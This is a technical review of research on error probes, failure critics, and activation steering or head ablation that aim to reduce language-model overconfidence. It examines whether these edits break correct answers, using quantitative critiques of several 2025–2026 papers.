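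If leaving an error is as bad as breaking a correct answer, editing is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is wrong exceeds 50%. This threshold falls to 17% if leaving an error is five times as bad ($k = 5$) and rises to 83% if it is one-fifth as bad ($k = 1/5$). A lower threshold catches more errors but also edits more correct answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which would suit the case where both are equally bad if the probe's scores were accurate probabilities and the edit never failed.

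An edit that tries to replace the answer sometimes fails, so its threshold also depends on $e$ and $b$. If breaking a correct answer does $\lambda$ times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the edit is worth making when $q > \lambda b/(e + \lambda b)$. With $e = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the threshold is 40% when harm and benefit count equally and 67% when harm counts three times as much. Zhang's formula for the value of revision includes the same weight on harm and a penalty for extra computation, but Zhang tested only the case where harm and benefit count equally and computation carries no penalty.

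The idea comes from research on classifiers with a reject option, which can decline to answer. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described in general terms how rejecting more cases reduces errors. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) sets out a common version of the penalties, with 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and $\rho$ for a rejection. Answering has an expected penalty of $q$, so the best policy is to reject when $q > \rho$. Lowering confidence is a mild form of rejection, and $k = 5$ corresponds to $\rho = 1/6$.

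Chow's rule needs the true probability of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A high AUROC does not show that the probabilities are accurate, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Even an accurate error score can become inaccurate when the model is right more or less often than before. Suppose a probe correctly assigns an answer a 50% chance of being wrong, on questions where the model is right 60% of the time. On questions where the model is right 95% of the time, the same reading would mean a chance of about 7%, provided that correct and wrong answers each produce the same spread of readings as before. A threshold chosen on the harder questions would then trigger far too many edits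 on the easier ones.

A probe that has learned to recognize familiar errors may give a low error score to an unfamiliar kind of question, and adjusting the threshold for how harmful each kind of mistake is won't fix that. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting such cases, which differ from the training data, from rejecting ambiguous ones.

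### When accurate predictions led to worse outcomes

The clearest case of harm comes from agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as web searches. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's latest step whether the agent would fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 94% on tasks outside its training set. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per task.

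On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, acting on the predictions never helped.

| | Success without the critic | Range over four versions of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |

Vasudev and colleagues trace the damage to interventions in the first two steps, on questions that the agent would otherwise have answered correctly almost immediately. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right name, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted it. The agent then began searching, triggered more interruptions and ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

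None of the six thresholds tried with Qwen-3-8B solved the problem, and the best still left success three points below the unassisted agent. Interrupting at random as often as the critic did gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. With 100 questions, that difference is well within chance, so most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. Perfect prediction would have added only 4.0 to 7.7 points, which means undoing an action rescued between 11% and 18% of failing attempts.

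In one run, a Qwen-3-8B agent succeeded on 58 of 100 questions without the intervention. The intervention rescued 7 of the 42 failures and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes. At these rates, it would have broken even only if the agent's accuracy had been about 47%. The paper's larger totals are less trustworthy. For GLM-4.7, they include 58 rescued tasks and 13 spoiled ones over two tests, which would be a clear gain, but the agent's success rate did not rise on either test.

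Harder tasks gave the opposite result, as the formula predicts. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where Qwen-3-8B completed only 5.8% of tasks, the interventions raised success by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues had used a 50-task pilot to predict a gain, and they recommend running one before any deployment. But the agent succeeded on only about five tasks in each run of the pilot, too few to estimate the damage rate with any precision.

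A failure predictor may also have a high AUROC without detecting anything about the attempt in progress. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines failure predictors for agents that repair software. A score for problem difficulty alone had an AUROC of 92%, while predictors that used information from the attempt reached only 62–63%. Vasudev and colleagues pooled their critic's results over many tasks and three models, so some of its 94% could come from recognizing hard tasks and weak agents, which would not identify the attempts an interruption could save.

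Internal edits can go wrong in the same way. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 78.7%. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations improved accuracy by at most 4%, but a strong edit lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6%.

Zhang's results suggest that gating can still improve accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accepting every revision lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a gate that decided when to revise raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, accepting every revision raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, partly because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on fresh questions.

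## Can one fixed edit reduce overconfidence without hurting correct answers?

A fixed edit needs no detector, but it can leave correct answers unchanged only if the parts of the model it changes behave differently when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

### Finding the components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. It studies two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA and NQOpen, which ask for short factual answers, and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

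To trace the rating back to its causes, the researchers needed a number they could compute before the model wrote anything. They compared the logits of six high ratings with those of six low ones:

$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \,\in\, \{70,75,80,85,90,99\}} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \,\in\, \{0,10,15,20,25,30\}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$. A large $D$ means the model is about to state high confidence.

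For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues then replaced the model's answer with the correct one, kept the rest of the prompt the same and measured how $D$ changed. Confidence rose on some questions but fell sharply on others, even though the new answer was correct. They based their search on the questions where it fell sharply.

The search scored every attention head and every layer's feed-forward network by how much its output changed between the two versions of the prompt, multiplied by how sensitive $D$ was to that change. The highest-scoring components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nearly all of them were feed-forward networks, and eight of the top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets.

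Several early feed-forward networks had scores in Llama's top ten, but replacing the output of any one of them left $D$ unchanged. By contrast, removing the circuit's 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of all those in the model, eliminated 74–79% of $D$.

### What the edit did to calibration

Zhao and colleagues edited the ten highest-ranked components in two ways at the last token before the rating. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average output on prompts that contained the correct answer. Steering subtracted a vector $v$ multiplied by a strength $\alpha$.

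The vector $v$ is the average difference between a component's output after the model's own wrong answer and its output after the correct one. Both versions use the same averages on every question. They act only while the model rates its confidence, so the answers don't change.

| ECE, in points | Before | Mean ablation | Best steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 49.2 | 29.5 | 11.1 |
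| Qwen, NQOpen | 55.1 | 37.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 28.1 | 26.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama, PopQA | 57.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 50.7 | 24.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama, MMLU | 17.1 | 16.6 | 7.4 |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because it shows the best result from several steering strengths tried on the same questions. Steering also worked on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it cut ECE on PopQA from 64.7 to 6.8 points.

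These improvements are large, but Zhao and colleagues do not report them separately for correct and wrong answers. They give ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves for all answers together, and lowering confidence on every answer can improve all three when a model is this overconfident.

The published figures allow a rough comparison with a model that states the same confidence on every question. Qwen answered about 17% of the PopQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 66%. A model that always stated 17% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of $0.17 \times 0.83 = 0.141$, although its ratings would contain no information about which answers were right. The best steering strength achieved a Brier score of 0.130, only slightly better. On MMLU, where Qwen's accuracy was 62.5%, always stating 62.5% would score 0.234, which is better than the best steered score of 0.263.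 So most of the gain seems to come from lower confidence overall, and the edited ratings remain a poor guide to which answers to trust.

The harm to correct answers is clearer with stronger steering. At $\alpha = 0.8$, Qwen's ECE on PopQA was 17.0 points and its Brier score was 0.170. Both figures match its accuracy, as they would if it stated zero confidence in every answer, so the edit had apparently removed the confidence from nearly all the correct answers too.

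Zhao and colleagues also did not compare their steering vector with random ones. This comparison can matter. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) shows that steering with a vector representing how ambiguous a question is had little effect on calibration and did not consistently beat steering with 20 random directions.

### Confidence in whatever the model has said

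The most important result for selective correction comes from a control experiment on PopQA, in which Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of text and repeated the search each time. For example, Qwen had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in $D$ | Top-ten components shared with the original search |
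|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was right, wrong or absurd. The researchers conclude that the circuit raises confidence in the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title with experiments that include steering a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B.

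The steering vector was meant to represent overconfidence, but it seems to represent the difference between the model's own answer and anyone else's. If the same components also raise confidence when the model's own answer is correct, subtracting the vector will lower that confidence too. The control does not prove this, since it covers one model and one question set, and all the original answers were wrong. Applying the edit to correct answers and measuring how far their confidence falls would test this directly.

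A more selective target for the edit may exist. Zhao and colleagues also ran their search on the questions where inserting the correct answer raised confidence. The top ten components from this search included none of the first ten. They might respond to correctness, but the researchers did not edit them.

### Other evidence on where stated confidence forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also finds that Gemma 3 27B stores an evaluation of its own answer at the line break after the answer, then retrieves it when asked for a rating. Steering at the line break changed stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25, while steering just before the rating had the largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

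The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second rating fell, even though its question and answer were unchanged. An edit at this position can therefore lower confidence in a correct answer as easily as in a wrong one. It could also make the ratings worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which the unedited ratings did with an AUROC of 71%. Lowering every rating by the same amount would preserve their order, but pushing most of them to the bottom of the scale would not.

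Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions in which models encode accuracy and stated confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Moving activations along the confidence direction would therefore barely change the accuracy signal and would shift confidence whether or not the answer is likely to be correct.

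Near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can also give correlated scores, because the activations vary more in some directions than in others.

The steering results fit the idea that the vector raises or lowers confidence in general. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45.3%. Steering lowered it to 18.2% or raised it to 85.8%, depending on the sign and strength of the vector. A vector built only from MATH also worked on general knowledge questions. But Miao and Ungar report these effects as averages over all questions, so the results do not show whether confidence changed more on questions the model answered incorrectly.

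When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, stronger steering of the rating made the answers less accurate, so Miao and Ungar use a separate run for the rating. They also vary the steering according to an internal estimate of accuracy, rather than using a fixed edit, and report that this improves calibration by a factor of four to seven.

In some models, overconfidence may have no compact source that an edit could remove. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. If the story rules out only one box, the model should conclude that the pencil "might" be in either of the other two. They used a second network, called a transcoder, to break the model's computation into thousands of features, and ranked the features by how much they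 favoured wording that expressed certainty or uncertainty.

Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect. This model seems to express certainty by default unless a small group of features overrides it. Tripling the activity of the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers that were wrongly worded as certain, but changed only one of 241 unjustified top scores in numerical ratings.

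Mazzaccara and colleagues applied this boost only to answers they already knew were wrong, and they do not report how many justified statements of certainty it would have weakened in the same stories. In a somewhat more encouraging second test, they applied the boost to every question in a set about probable and improbable events, such as starting a fire with kindling or eating soup from a bucket. The number of "very certain" replies about probable events stayed the same, while stronger boosts produced steadily more uncertainty about improbable ones. The same edit can evidently affect different inputs differently. But the test measured how certain the replies sounded, not how many errors the boost corrected or how many correct answers it harmed.

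### How CoCHI chooses which attention heads to switch off

Ren and colleagues try to make a fixed edit selective by choosing its targets more carefully. Their method, CoCHI (Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention), adjusts answer probability by switching off a few attention heads. It adapts a technique from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) for identifying what each head contributes to a task.

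Causal head gating multiplies every head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the gates, to make a target text as probable as possible. It runs once with a small penalty that pushes the gates open and once with one that pushes them closed. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open in both runs, and interferes with it if its gate closes in both. If the gate follows the penalty, the head is irrelevant to the task.

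CoCHI uses the technique in five steps:

1. Sort the model's answers into four groups: correct or wrong, with an answer probability above or below 0.5. Take up to ten examples from each group.
2. For each group, train the gates to reproduce the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, under the two opposite penalties.
3. Give each head two scores for each group. Its "necessary" score is its final gate value under pressure to close, and its "sufficient" score is the value under pressure to stay open. A head supports a group's answers if both scores are at least 0.5.
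4. Pool the heads that support confident wrong answers with the heads that do not support confident correct ones. Rank the pool by the higher of each head's two scores.
5. Set the output of the top few heads to zero on every question, whichever group its answer would fall into: ten heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and eight in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

The scores measure less than their names imply. If a gate stays open when it is being pushed to stay open, that does not show that the head is sufficient for anything. The printed formula also has the penalties reversed, but this would not change the list of heads because steps 3 and 4 treat the two scores the same way.

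A more serious problem is that step 4 does not exclude heads that support both correct and incorrect confident answers. Suppose a model correctly answers "Ottawa" when asked for Canada's capital but wrongly answers "Sydney" for Australia's. The same head might copy the country's name from each question. CoCHI could switch that head off for supporting the error, even though the correct answer needs it too. Nam and colleagues describe a contrastive version of their technique that might help, since it is designed to find heads that matter for one task but not another.

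A different flaw in the ranking is that heads that interfere with confident correct answers have two low scores, so they rank last and are unlikely to be switched off. The heads most likely to be selected from that half of the pool are ones that the correct answers don't need.

The choice of heads may also be unstable. Nam and colleagues repeated their procedure with ten random seeds. On syntax questions, 68–73% of heads appeared to help in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. Results were more consistent on mathematics questions, where 18–38% of heads appeared to help in all ten runs. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the same task. With at most ten examples per group, CoCHI could easily choose different heads from one run to the next, and Ren and colleagues do not report how often it did.

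### Results on multiple-choice tests

Ren and colleagues tested the three models on five benchmarks with four options per question: MMLU, two sets of medical exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE) and two sets of science questions (OpenBookQA and SciQ). The MMLU results are typical. The accuracy shown for temperature scaling is also the unedited model's accuracy.

| MMLU | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, CoCHI | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI |
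|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.1% ± 0.6 | 61.2% ± 6.3 | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% ± 0.5 | 67.3% ± 0.2 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% ± 1.2 | 61.0% ± 0.4 | 9.0 ± 1.8 | 8.5 ± 0.2 |

CoCHI had the lower ECE for all three models, as it did on MedMCQA and SciQ. The differences on these three benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, and many were no larger than the variation between runs. For LLaMA on MMLU, the gain in accuracy was 1.1 points and the spread was 6.3, so accuracy may have fallen substantially in some runs.

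Gemma's accuracy on SciQ after the edit is even stranger, at 93.5% with a spread of 10.7 points, compared with 92% for the unedited model. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if there were three runs, one must have scored about 81% and the other two almost 100%. Either the edit is very unstable or the printed spread is wrong.

The stable average accuracy is also partly due to how Ren and colleagues chose the number of heads to switch off. They tried between one and 20, and chose the number with the lowest ECE among those that reduced accuracy by no more than 1%.

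The CoCHI paper also varied the boundary between confident and unconfident answers, again with LLaMA on MMLU. It describes the method as relatively stable, but at four of the five alternative boundaries ECE was between 6.4 and 7.1 points, higher than for temperature scaling. At the fifth, 0.2, ECE was 5.6. The most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, so at that boundary every answer counts as confident and the unconfident groups are empty. CoCHI did nearly as well there as at its best setting, which raises doubts about how much it gains from having four groups.

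### Did it matter which heads were switched off?

Ren and colleagues compared CoCHI with other ways of choosing heads in LLaMA. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on MMLU | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CoCHI's top ten | 61.2% | 4.9 |
| All that support confident wrong answers | 20.4% | 47.5 |
| All that do not support confident correct answers | 23.9% | 15.2 |
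| Only those labelled "interfering" for confident correct answers | 42.7% | 6.9 |
| Both full sets together | 21.9% | 38.5 |
| Random heads, "size-matched" | 21.1% | 43.3 |

Switching off all the heads that support confident errors reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 21.1%. Removing that many heads apparently ruins the model whichever ones they are, so the comparison does not show what the heads that support errors do, or whether correct answers also depend on them.

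The random mask is also a poor control for CoCHI. The paper does not specify which of the other masks it matches in size. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and Nam and colleagues cite several studies in which removing many heads made little difference, so removing ten at random would be unlikely to reduce the model to guessing. The random mask was probably much larger. A fair test would compare CoCHI's ten heads with many random sets of ten, choosing among those sets by ECE in the same way. Without that comparison, the results show that switching off a few heads is much safer than switching off many, but not that CoCHI finds the right ones.

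Ren and colleagues label heads "interfering" if they close under pressure to close and stay open under pressure to stay open. Nam and colleagues would call these heads irrelevant. Switching them all off lowered accuracy by 17 points. Removing them together is evidently harmful even though each looks dispensable on its own, so the method cannot treat them as noise.

### Were the correct answers preserved?

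Ren and colleagues say that CoCHI reduces overconfident errors "while preserving correct predictions". As evidence, they report overall accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) of some of the four groups.

Surprisingly, the edit reduced ECE more on unconfident correct answers than on confident wrong answers, its intended target. ECE on the unconfident correct answers fell by about 10 points on MMLU and 9 on MedMCQA. Since ECE within such a group only reflects average confidence, this means that confidence in those answers rose. If the answers stayed the same, the edit did more to raise confidence in correct answers than to lower it in wrong ones. That would be useful, but the edit might also have raised confidence in unconfident wrong answers, for which the paper gives no figures.

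Confident correct answers most need protection, but the paper reports only that tuning kept their increase in ECE below 1.5 points. If we again assume that the answers did not change, their average probability fell by less than 1.5 points. Even with such a small average drop, a few answers could have lost most of their confidence.

The paper does not report how many answers the edit fixed or broke. For LLaMA on MMLU, the average gain of 1.1 points means 11 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. The edit could have fixed 11 answers and broken none, or fixed 111 and broken 100, which would be a damage rate of about 17%.

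## Can a model's internal activity reveal an error, and is that enough to fix it?

A gated edit needs a detector that works without an answer key. This is usually an error probe, which uses a model's activations to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a typical way to build one. The researchers had nine open models solve 100 competition mathematics problems step by step. They labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and stored the activations $h$ at its last token. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the activations into a probability of error:

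$$p(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until wrong solutions tend to get high scores and correct ones low scores. Because $w$ has one entry for each number in $h$, a researcher can also use it as a direction for steering the model.

One problem was to find how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives five litres a day. Qwen2.5-3B multiplied the daily total by 30 instead of 7, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe estimated a 93% chance that the solution was wrong.

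A probe's score on its own training examples means little, because with thousands of numbers per activation and only 100 solutions, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researchers therefore chose the layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the solutions and tests on the rest. They also tested several of the probes on 200 new problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC was about 95% both in cross-validation and on the new problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 91.8% to 72.4% on the new problems, and for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 70.3% to 81.1%. A hundred problems are evidently too few to estimate a probe's quality precisely.

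### What a probe may have learned instead of error

Like the failure predictors for software agents, an error probe can have a high AUROC without detecting any mistakes. If a model always gets easy arithmetic right and hard geometry wrong, a probe that only recognizes geometry would have an AUROC of 100%, but it could not identify which of two attempts at the same problem was wrong.

To check whether the probe was detecting errors or just hard problems, the researchers had models attempt each of 50 problems five times, then compared the probe's scores on problems with both correct and wrong attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for correct ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 65%, far below the 95% measured across different problems. The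 probe seems to detect something about the individual attempt, but much of its success probably comes from recognizing hard problems. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two averages were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.45.

How well a probe detects errors also depends on the topic. Probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 54–55% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so they would be almost useless there.

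Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found two more ways that a probe's results can mislead. Zolfaghari trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and a probe separated their activations almost perfectly. But a probe did just as well on two more copies trained on random data unrelated to correctness, with an AUROC of 99–100%, because extra training leaves a recognizable trace whatever its content. The probe for wrong answers also depended on the wording of the questions, and its AUROC fell to 52–59% on paraphrases.

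Even unseen test examples can be too similar to the training examples. Identical activations that had ended up in both sets inflated Zolfaghari's first control. It is safer to assign each group of related examples entirely to training or entirely to testing.

### Is the signal missing from the text?

*Hidden Error Awareness* claims that models detect their own errors internally but conceal them in what they write. Its main evidence is a probe that used Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the first step of each solution to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 78.7%, compared with 59.0% for a classifier that read the text of the same step.

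The text classifier was a weak baseline, however, because it relied on word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words, and could not check a calculation. In the milk problem, the false statement that a week has 30 days is written out in the second step. A stronger text-based method, such as another language model, might have narrowed the gap. The estimate of 78.7% is also uncertain. It comes from 89 solutions, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 63.4–84.0%.

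It is also unclear how much of the signal is present from the start. The paper reports that probing the first step gives 98% of the performance of probing the full solution, but that ratio comes from only 89 solutions, where the scores were 78.7% and 80.0%. On the larger set of 200 problems, the full-solution probe reached 95.3%.

The researchers also found that 65% of wrong solutions had both a stated confidence of at least 4 out of 5 and a probe score above 0.5. These are the confident errors that a gate should catch. But the paper does not report how many correct solutions also met both conditions, so the figure is not enough to estimate how many correct solutions such a gate would disturb.

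### Four attempts to use the signal

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* then tested whether the probe could help two models answer correctly. The starting accuracies below differ because the experiments used different sets of problems.

| Accuracy before and after | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, best strength tried | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choosing the lowest probe score among 12 attempts | 60% → 62% | 70% → 70% |
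| Majority vote over 12 attempts, without the probe | 60% → 75% | 70% → 75% |
| Revising every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Revising only the answers known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Copying activations from a correct attempt | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

**Steering.** The edit subtracted part of the activation along the probe's direction. With $\hat{w}$ as the direction scaled to length 1,

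$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the component along $\hat{w}$, and at $\alpha = 8$ it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. The 3B model's six-point loss and the 7B model's four-point gain, mentioned earlier, both came at $\alpha = 8$. The researchers report only net accuracy, so either change could include many fixed answers and many broken ones.

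**Selecting an attempt.** The model writes up to 12 solutions with its activations unchanged, and the probe picks the one with the lowest error score. A correct solution was among the 12 for 88% of problems with the 3B model and 91% with the 7B model, yet the probe did little better than choosing at random. This result is evidence that the probe is poor at detecting which attempts at the same problem are wrong. The paper instead counts it as evidence that the signal can't correct errors, a conclusion it supports less well.

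The researchers tested revision by prompting the model to review its solution. When they used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, accuracy rose by one point, which means revision corrected about 3% of them. No detector could pick out wrong answers better than the answer key, so none could have made this form of revision worthwhile. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points. If revision fixed the same errors in both cases, it must have broken about 6% of the correct answers.

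On problems with both correct and wrong attempts, the researchers replaced the activations of a new attempt with those of a correct one, or blended the two. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero. Both methods are harsh tests of the error signal because they also change everything else in the activation, including information about which step of the solution the model has reached.

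In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That result does not fit the paper's conclusion that every intervention failed, but it is hardly a success. The published percentages match a set of 15 problems, which would mean a net gain of two correct answers.

### Seven models and no corrected answers

In *Before the First Token*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 552 factual questions, mostly trivia. They trained probes on the activations just before the first token of the answer and compared the probes with output confidence, calculated from the token probabilities of the finished answer.

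| | Accuracy | AUROC, best probe | AUROC, output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M parameters) | 13.2% | 67.7% | 63.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 66.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 67.1% | 75.2% |

The probe works before the model writes anything, which would help a system decide whether to answer at all. But output confidence, which is easier to obtain, was better for judging finished answers in every model with at least 410 million parameters. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) likewise finds no consistent advantage for probes over confidence in six code-writing models that refine a whole text in stages rather than writing it token by token.

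Roy and colleagues also claim that a monitor for Pythia-1.4B would correctly flag 66.3% of false answers, but this misreads the AUROC at one position. AUROC measures only how well the monitor's scores rank false answers against correct ones. The share of false answers flagged depends on the threshold, as does the number of correct answers flagged by mistake.

Steering along the probe's direction corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. Roy and colleagues do not report how it affected answers that were already right.

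Without that figure, or a count of how many answers changed, the zero is hard to interpret. An edit would produce the same result if it were too weak to change any words, replaced every wrong answer with another wrong answer, or reduced the output to nonsense. The smallest models may also have had nothing to recover, since a model that answers 10% of trivia questions correctly probably never learned most of the facts.

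### When broken text counts as a changed answer

Zolfaghari's steering experiment shows that an edit can appear to change a model's honesty when it has only damaged the model's writing. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the copy trained on wrong answers and the copy trained on correct ones. Adding it should have made the correct copy less accurate, and subtracting it should have done the opposite. Steering strength is measured in multiples of the average activation length.

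| Share of 60 answers graded incorrect | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B, first run | 53% | 43% | 48% | 45% | 57% |

For Llama, the share of incorrect answers jumped whether the vector was added or subtracted at strength 1. Zolfaghari read five outputs from each setting and found that most of the steered ones from Llama repeated a single token or short string dozens of times. The other models had the same problem to varying degrees.

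The grading program classified each output by whether it was closer in meaning to a reference correct answer or a reference incorrect one, so it counted even repeated syllables as right or wrong answers. In the Gemma-2-2B run, the incorrect share fell from 48% to 43% at a strength of −1. This apparent correction of three answers is within the range of chance, and some of those outputs may not have been answers at all. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the experiment and suggests checking fluency before grading. Counting unreadable outputs separately would prevent the same error in a table of fixed and broken answers.

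### Three ways of choosing a direction

The steering in *Hidden Error Awareness* and in Roy and colleagues' paper used directions taken from probes. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared probe directions with two alternatives in a much smaller, 3-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle.

Each puzzle gives six numbers and a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model could multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If a move makes the target unreachable, the model has to write "BACK", return to an earlier set of numbers and try again. A program labels every step by whether the target is still reachable. The model solved about 71% of its test puzzles.

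Nwadike and colleagues used probes to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probes did better than chance from early in a solution and reached an AUROC of about 94% by the end. Puzzles with the same target often have almost identical solutions, so the researchers kept them in the same part of the data.

They then derived steering vectors in three ways:

- a probe's weights
- the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect attempts
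- direct optimization, which adjusts a vector until it makes the correct final answer as probable as possible

They counted improved and worsened answers separately, on the same 256 puzzles with and without steering. These are some of the results for attention heads:

| Direction | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, all heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference in averages | 5 | 4 |
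| Direct optimization | 5 | 3 |

Steering fixed at most five answers in any of these comparisons. None of the three results is distinguishable from no effect. The most favourable was five answers fixed and three broken, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance most of the time ($p = 0.73$). If the model got about 71% of these puzzles right, five fixes would correct roughly 7% of its errors. Steering randomly chosen heads did about as well as steering selected ones, and steering at several points in each solution mostly broke more answers.

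The failure of direct optimization is the most informative, because its vector does not depend on a probe. During training, the vector made the correct answer more likely when it followed reasoning the model had already written. In the test, the model also had to write new reasoning, and the advantage disappeared.

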